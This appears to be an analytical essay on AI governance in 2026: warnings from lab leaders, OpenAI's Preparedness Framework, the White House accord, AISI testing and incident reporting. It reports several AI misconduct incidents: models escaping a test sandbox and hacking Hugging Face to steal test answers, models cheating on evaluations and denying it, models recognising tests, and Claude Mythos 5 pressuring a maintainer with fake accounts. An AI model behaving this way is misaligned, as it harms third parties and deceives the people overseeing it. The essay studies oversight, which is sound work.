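Amodei's second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came out after the order, which he welcomed as a modest step. He wanted the government to require tests of powerful models and to be able to block their release, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might well have missed them. He thought the evidence was now undeniable, mainly citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a risk frontier models posed to computer security. In June and July, officials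 restricted several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models.

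About a week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they ever needed to, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

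More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a count of signatures from three companies on the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
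| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares were small, but many of the signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Amodei went further on the weekend of 12 September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now supported slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of AI agents might do. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12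 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day.

On 13 September, President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also did not want to lose America's lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But on 19 September he announced an "AI Force" to coordinate responses to AI systems that get out of control, while promising not to stifle progress, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). On 25 September, Gold (2026),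 in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, still found the White House and its allies almost alone in opposing ground rules.

By the end of the month, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and six companies had signed a voluntary White House safety accord. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. This was presumably the AI Force renamed, since Trump had just ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

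### The writing, the incidents or the models?

American officials may have been responding to what people wrote, to incidents such as the breach, or to the models' abilities. The dates can rule out some of these explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect.

| Official action | Warnings already public | Breach already public? | Capabilities already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 1 June | January essay | No | Mythos Preview's effect on computer security |
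| First restrictions on new models, June–July | January essay, perhaps June essay | No | Similar abilities in newer models |
| AI Force, China hotline and accord, September | All three essays and the July statement | Yes | The same, and AI speeding up AI research |

Neither the breach, the July statement nor the September essay can explain what the government did in June. The models' capabilities are the best explanation, because they were part of the officials' reasoning. Nolan reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding abilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. The evidence that the January essay influenced the government is weaker, since it consists of little more than the essay's earlier date and shared subject.

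Amodei's June essay also supports this explanation. He recalls that most policymakers were hard to convince in earlier years, when AI looked like just another consumer technology. As the head of a leading AI company, he was better placed than almost anyone to persuade them. If he needed a more powerful model to make his case, less prominent writers probably did too.

September is harder to explain, because by then all three possible causes were present. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. The public also knew of other incidents, including attacks by Google's Gemini on three companies that spring. But when Trump announced the AI Force, the Hugging Face breach had been public for about two months, whereas the September essay had been out for a week. The accord also calls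 for outside evaluators, which were the first step in Amodei's plan. So the essay may well have affected when the government acted and what the companies agreed to. The Chinese state visit that Trump hosted that month may explain the hotline instead.

The explanations also overlap. Amodei gave the breach as one of his reasons for writing, so some of the essay's influence is due to the breach. But the breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and many officials could have dismissed it as one company's embarrassing mistake if nobody had explained why it mattered. Birkland found that focusing events have more effect when an organised group has proposals ready. The AI employees published one within about a week, and they had probably started work on it before the breach, because collecting signatures from so many rival companies takes time.

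The order of events alone can't show how much public warnings influenced officials. Companies also lobby in private, and officials may learn of an incident or a new capability before the public does. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the September essay. The nearest comparison is 2023, when warnings were also prominent but the models were much weaker and nothing like the Hugging Face breach had happened. The US government issued an executive order that year too, though the next president revoked it within a day of taking office. So a prominent warning may be able to help produce official action without a serious incident, at least when the president is open to regulation.

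### Can people trust warnings from AI companies?

Most of the signatories and authors in the 2026 sequence worked for companies that make AI, and critics have pointed out how they might benefit. Warning that a technology is immensely powerful is also a kind of advertising for it. Quartz, a business news site, thought the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". The Decoder, which covers AI news, observed that the June essay appeared in the same week as a new Anthropic model, shortly after the company filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies called the September warnings overblown or self-serving.

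Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because it does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had just had two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares, and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, so Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

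Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI companies can just stop if they believe what they are building is unsafe, and that nobody needs to force them.

Martin's description of the industry as a prisoner's dilemma is a fairly good answer to Kratsios. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by carrying on, no matter what its rivals do. A sincere company could therefore keep building while asking the government to restrain everyone. An insincere company could do the same, so outsiders cannot tell from a company's conduct whether it is sincere.

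Defenders of the executives also point out that warnings can cost them money. AI shares fell after the September essay, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. These costs matter, but Basu reports that OpenAI was still looking for at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have included that warning as much out of legal caution as out of conscience.

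How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

**odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)**

Suppose a politician thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. A self-interested executive might warn of it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so the warning should raise the politician's estimate only to about 27%. A scientist with nothing to sell might give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so that warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a self-interested warning is weak evidence rather than no evidence.

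Independent checks can partly make up for that weakness. Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated it, so the public does not have to rely on an AI company's word that it happened.

An executive's conflict of interest is a better reason to distrust his remedy than to distrust his account of the danger. In Anthropic's defence, the company supported transparency laws in California and New York that apply to its own models, and it committed to admitting outside evaluators before any law required it. But rules that a rich company can easily afford may still keep smaller ones out, so it makes sense to let people outside the industry decide what a slowdown would involve.

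### Was the July statement too mild?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had the opposite complaint about the July statement. The signatories began by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers with a similar disagreement about a bridge would close it immediately. He thought that phrases such as "security measures" and "strengthen oversight" made the problem sound like one that ordinary methods could solve. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

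Soares did like some of it, especially the open admission that AI development might outrun human control. Mowshowitz agreed with several of his criticisms but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. It might also have misrepresented the people who signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they did not want a pause.

The comparison with 2023 mostly favours the milder wording. Few of the interviewed signatories of the March letter expected anyone to meet its bold request. The July statement's signatures are more informative because its request was modest enough that signatories could plausibly support it as written. But Soares was right that milder wording has a drawback. Readers cannot tell from the statement how likely the signatories think a disaster is, and a government could spend years developing "tools" without deciding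 when to use them.

The signatories' leverage may matter more than how strongly they word their request. A reader of Mowshowitz's post cited November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. The board reinstated him within days. Those employees were pressuring their own company, which could not operate without them. In July 2026, about 4% of the staff at three companies had signed by the first evening. They made no threats and were asking the government to change its policy.

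### Which parts of institutional wisdom a warning can supply

Warnings contribute most to learning. Employees at AI companies see new models and their test results before most officials do. The July statement showed Washington that senior people at rival companies took the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to ask for help. But this kind of learning depends on someone choosing to speak and someone else listening. On 29 September the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems.

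Warnings can also help with judging, but the people who write them do not represent everyone the technology affects. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe, and it is hard to see why AI researchers should decide for them which risks matter most.

The signatories of 2026 lacked the authority to make the government or one another's companies act in time. It was Trump who decided to dismiss their warnings on a Sunday and to announce the AI Force the following Saturday. Congress remained divided, and Garekar thought it was unlikely to pass a significant AI safety law before a major incident.

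An open letter has no procedure for correcting a rule it proposes. The 2023 signatories set their threshold at GPT-4, which the leading models passed long ago, and nobody had the job of updating it. Amodei has been quicker to revise his proposals. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. An essayist can replace a proposal in two months, but a law such as the Delaney Clause is much harder to revise.

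## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make in advance?

Many of the people who signed the July statement worked for companies that had already published rules about when they would stop. Anthropic wrote the first set in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. These rules are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated precaution, or to stop, if one of its models reaches a stated capability. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, the people who make such a promise have the authority to carry it out or change it.

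### How an if-then commitment works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because events in 2026 tested it. In the version that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the commitment on cyberattacks has four parts:

1. The *threshold* describes what a dangerous model could do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the wording. A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended real-world systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when it has only a general goal.
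2. The *test* shows whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI evaluates models during development and asks experts for their assessments.
3. The *safeguard* is the protection OpenAI must have in place. At a lower level, called "High", it must sufficiently reduce the risks before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans a release.
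4. The *stop rule* covers the time before adequate safeguards exist. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management has the final say, according to The Decoder.

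A promise like this can save time because the company makes the hard decision before it comes under pressure. Once a powerful model is nearly finished, customers are waiting for it, competitors are releasing theirs, and stopping is expensive. If the company already has a rule, anyone who wants to stop only has to show that the model has reached the threshold, instead of having to win the whole argument under that pressure. Of the four delays described earlier, the promise mainly shortens the time it takes to decide.

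OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026, shows that a company can respond to a possible danger faster than any legislature. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it announced this and said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

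But the promise didn't save time on safeguards. OpenAI had promised to stop until it specified adequate ones, so it evidently had not done so in 2025. That was understandable when no model was close to the threshold, but it left the work for when delay would matter most. A commitment also fails if the test misses a dangerous capability. OpenAI reduced this risk by acting when it could not rule the capability out, instead of waiting for proof. Several companies had done the same with biological weapons in 2025.

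A company has a selfish reason to keep a promise to stop developing or releasing a model only if breaking the promise would hurt it more than stopping. Breaking it can damage the company's reputation, drive away staff and, in some places, bring a fine. But the income a company gives up by stopping probably grows with the power of the model, and these penalties may not. If so, companies have the least selfish reason to keep the promise for the most powerful models, where it matters most.

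### The Seoul commitments and later revisions

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework that set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to do so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

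In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the non-profit METR counted twelve companies that had published such a framework. All twelve had signed the commitments, so 60% of the signatories had kept their simplest promise. That figure includes xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Mistral in France and Zhipu in China were among the signatories missing from METR's list.

Following a safety framework is harder than publishing one, and it is also harder for outsiders to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of eight promises that the Biden administration collected from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The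 scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that had published nothing about it would also get zero. The results are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how companies behaved.

Companies have also changed what they promise. The Future of Life Institute, which grades leading AI companies twice a year, found in its summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. The institute is hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but readers can check this finding by comparing the published versions of each company's promises.

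When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised stronger requirements for deciding when the company had sufficiently reduced a risk. But OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

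The clause about competitors makes commercial sense for any one company. But if every company had one, a single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

A company can loosen its safety framework in good faith. Companies that wrote frameworks in 2023 had to guess about models that nobody had built, and a company that could never correct those guesses would have the same problem as Congress had with the Delaney Clause. Revisions deserve the most suspicion when a model is approaching the old limit, because that is when the company gains most from moving it.

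### Did the July breach cross OpenAI's own line?

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought at least the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. The models had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits.

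Johnston also identified the best counterargument. OpenAI's definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those in the breach qualified. A model might also have to show it could find more severe flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system.

That doubt affects only the part of the definition about exploits. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal, and the breach seems to fit that description better. Whether it fits completely depends on how well defended Hugging Face was, how new the strategy was and what instructions the models had. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-August the public still did not know what OpenAI had asked the models to do. Outsiders therefore had good reason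 to suspect that the models met the definition of Critical, but they could not be sure.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a review with outside advisers. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, as High. It gave no rating for the other, a more capable research prototype. Nolan had reported in July that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A public rating would still have been useful, because it would have shown how OpenAI planned to apply the threshold to other models of similar ability.

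The company did more about Astra, which had no part in the breach. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs continued. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident and would add about 20% to the computing needed for some training.

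OpenAI also adopted a stop rule for individual training runs. Its automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the run. Unlike the Critical threshold, this rule has a time limit and leaves little room for argument about wording.

Whether OpenAI kept its original promise is debatable. It had pledged to halt development of a Critical model, but it halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. In its defence, it had established only that Astra might be Critical, and it was setting stricter standards at the same time. I think OpenAI partly complied, and it gave up enough in doing so to suggest that the framework had some influence.

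OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. The timing deserves suspicion, but the old wording did need work. In a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the High threshold for cyberattacks was vague, that the Critical one sounded "extremely high", and that OpenAI had not explained how much assurance its safeguards against misuse should provide. One way to judge a new version is to ask whether its Critical threshold clearly covers the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

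The summer's dispute resembled one in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. In both disputes, OpenAI had written the rule, tested the models and decided what the rule meant.

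### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies made new promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump at a White House lunch. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

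The accord calls for each company to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in detail in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's Super Intelligence Force in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

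| Layer | What the company should do | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal safety team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
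| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Even with the December dates, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings on time.

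The accord's four layers also lack capability thresholds and stop rules, the most useful parts of an if-then commitment. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still release a model that its new auditor considered dangerous.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. The December dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve but could argue for months about whether it has sufficiently reduced a risk. The auditors' independence is a harder problem.

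### Can promises become law?

Supporters of company promises can present them as drafts of later laws. Companies try out rules, and legislators then make the ones that work compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the best test of this argument. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. According to Fortune, the frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

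SB 53 supports the argument fairly well. Legislators did not have to invent the safety framework, because most leading American developers already had one. The legal duty to follow a framework came less than two and a half years after the first company framework, which is quick for legislation. The EU has also required frontier developers to adopt such a framework since August 2025.

The law also made the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex more consequential. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for the companies with the strictest duties, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For comparison, experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15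 million on computing just to investigate the July breach.

SB 53 lets each company decide most of what it promises. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage vagueness, because a company that has to follow whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California may be unable to enforce the company's most ambitious promises, though OpenAI may just have wanted a clear document for regulators.

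The duty to report incidents has gaps too. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, which studies AI law, finds it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach triggered any of these duties.

The opposite argument is that promises postpone laws, because politicians who don't want a law can point to the promises instead. The accord offers some evidence for this. On the day he signed it, Trump said the government would not limit AI development. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce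 the risks.

The federal record fits this argument, since more than three years later Congress had not turned the 2023 promises into a law on frontier models. But Congress might have been just as slow without the promises. California's legislators passed a law even though they were dealing with many of the same companies and the same promises. Promises seem to give reluctant legislators an excuse not to act, though they also make a law easier to write once legislators want one.

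The six signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but did not say when. They could have made this an if-then commitment too, by agreeing to support a law if any company missed a deadline or failed to fix a serious fault that an auditor found.

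## How can governments learn in time what a technology can do?

The September accord relies on AI companies to find out what their models can do, as do the companies' own frameworks. A government that depends on these companies learns mostly what they decide to tell it. Governments have also employed their own experts, tested technologies themselves, collected reports of things that went wrong, and asked panels of scientists what the evidence shows.

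### A technology office for Congress

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Congress created its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to give lawmakers early notice of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

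The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how the office (OTA) worked. The chair of any congressional committee could ask for a study, as could OTA's board, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Government agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for, and the board could vote to subpoena witnesses and documents. The staff compared options but did not recommend one. Finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, so a committee chair could not withhold an unwelcome one.

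The annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade. Over its lifetime, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, roughly 33 a year.

OTA's main weakness was its slowness. A full assessment often took one to two years, and critics said Congress couldn't wait that long. Others thought some reports were biased, or that OTA served only a small group of members. In 1995, when Congress was trying to shrink the government, the central argument against OTA was that other bodies already did its work. Congress ended OTA's funding, and the office closed on 29 September.

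Later events count against that argument. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and was one of the suggested replacements, produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because OTA's 750 documents included short papers and workshop proceedings, but the gap is very large. In 2019 GAO set up a new science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, almost exactly OTA's old limit. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

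It is harder to say how much Congress lost. According to *The Scientist*, OTA's reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable effect. A report can also improve a debate without changing the vote, and nobody can count those cases.

The law also forbade OTA to run laboratories or test facilities. That was reasonable for an office that could study technologies by reading and asking experts. But there may be nothing to read yet about a new AI model, and even its makers find out what it can do by testing it.

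### Testing models before release

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test AI models itself. Among other things, its researchers examine whether models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they persuade people. They try to test models before companies release them, and have found dozens of vulnerabilities that way.

AISI has no legal power to demand access to new models, so companies give it voluntarily (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI got its access back after 17 days, which is long enough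 for a company to release a model that AISI has never seen.

To estimate how long a government has to act, AISI compared leading open-weight models with the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If testers find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, officials may have less than half a year before criminals can download something similar. Browser makers, hospitals and banks need to improve their defences before then, because no one can recall a downloaded model.

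Tests can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported on how five frontier models behaved in cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating may make a model seem better at a task than it is. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were getting better at exploiting loopholes and at telling tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. A model that recognises a test may also seem safer than it is.

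The same month, one of AISI's own tests went wrong when AI agents acted against real people in a few runs. The institute had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said the incident did no harm.

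AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. So it is unclear whether Anthropic had made the models safer or they had just become better at spotting tests.

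Testing before release comes too late to prevent harm that happens during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI accepts that risks now emerge during development. It wants to help companies agree on good practice but does not seek to impose requirements.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

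Americans now learn much less about CAISI's work. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described CAISI as a tiny division with no permanent leader, whose staff were reporting to the White House. It also said the division had stopped publishing its research. CAISI has apparently changed its name too, since AISI now refers to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

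Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. Officials can also act on findings they don't publish, as they did when they delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. But without publication, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether the White House ignored an inconvenient result. OTA's bipartisan board and public reports offered some protection against both problems.

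### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided an accident while approaching an airport near Washington. They told their company but had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). About six weeks later, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It expected few pilots to report their mistakes to it because it could fine them and suspend their licences. It asked NASA to collect the reports instead, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

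NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains the process:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report about a hazard or an unsafe event.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They may phone the person for more detail.
3. If the danger needs attention, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, without naming the person who reported it.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of the report, and destroys the original.

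The reporter also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot reported the event within 10 days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. After about 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

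NASA received about 400 reports a month through the system when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports.

There is less evidence that the system prevents accidents, though NASA can point to individual fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about which way waiting aircraft should circle near a navigation beacon. These look like good fixes, but nobody knows how many crashes they prevented. The rise in reports is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more danger, more trust or just an easier online form.

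The system also receives more reports than its staff can fully process. When its director told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997, staff were fully processing only 20% of reports. NASA has no power to make an airport or airline fix anything.

### What AI companies must report

AI has nothing quite like this yet. Existing rules mostly require companies to report serious incidents to governments, and Congress is still considering a federal requirement. A bill introduced in June would also require the Commerce Department to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

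| Rule | Who tells whom | What they report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation system | Aviation workers tell NASA, voluntarily | Hazards and unsafe events | 10 days, to avoid a penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if a life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
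| EU code of practice for the AI Act | Developers that signed the code tell the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
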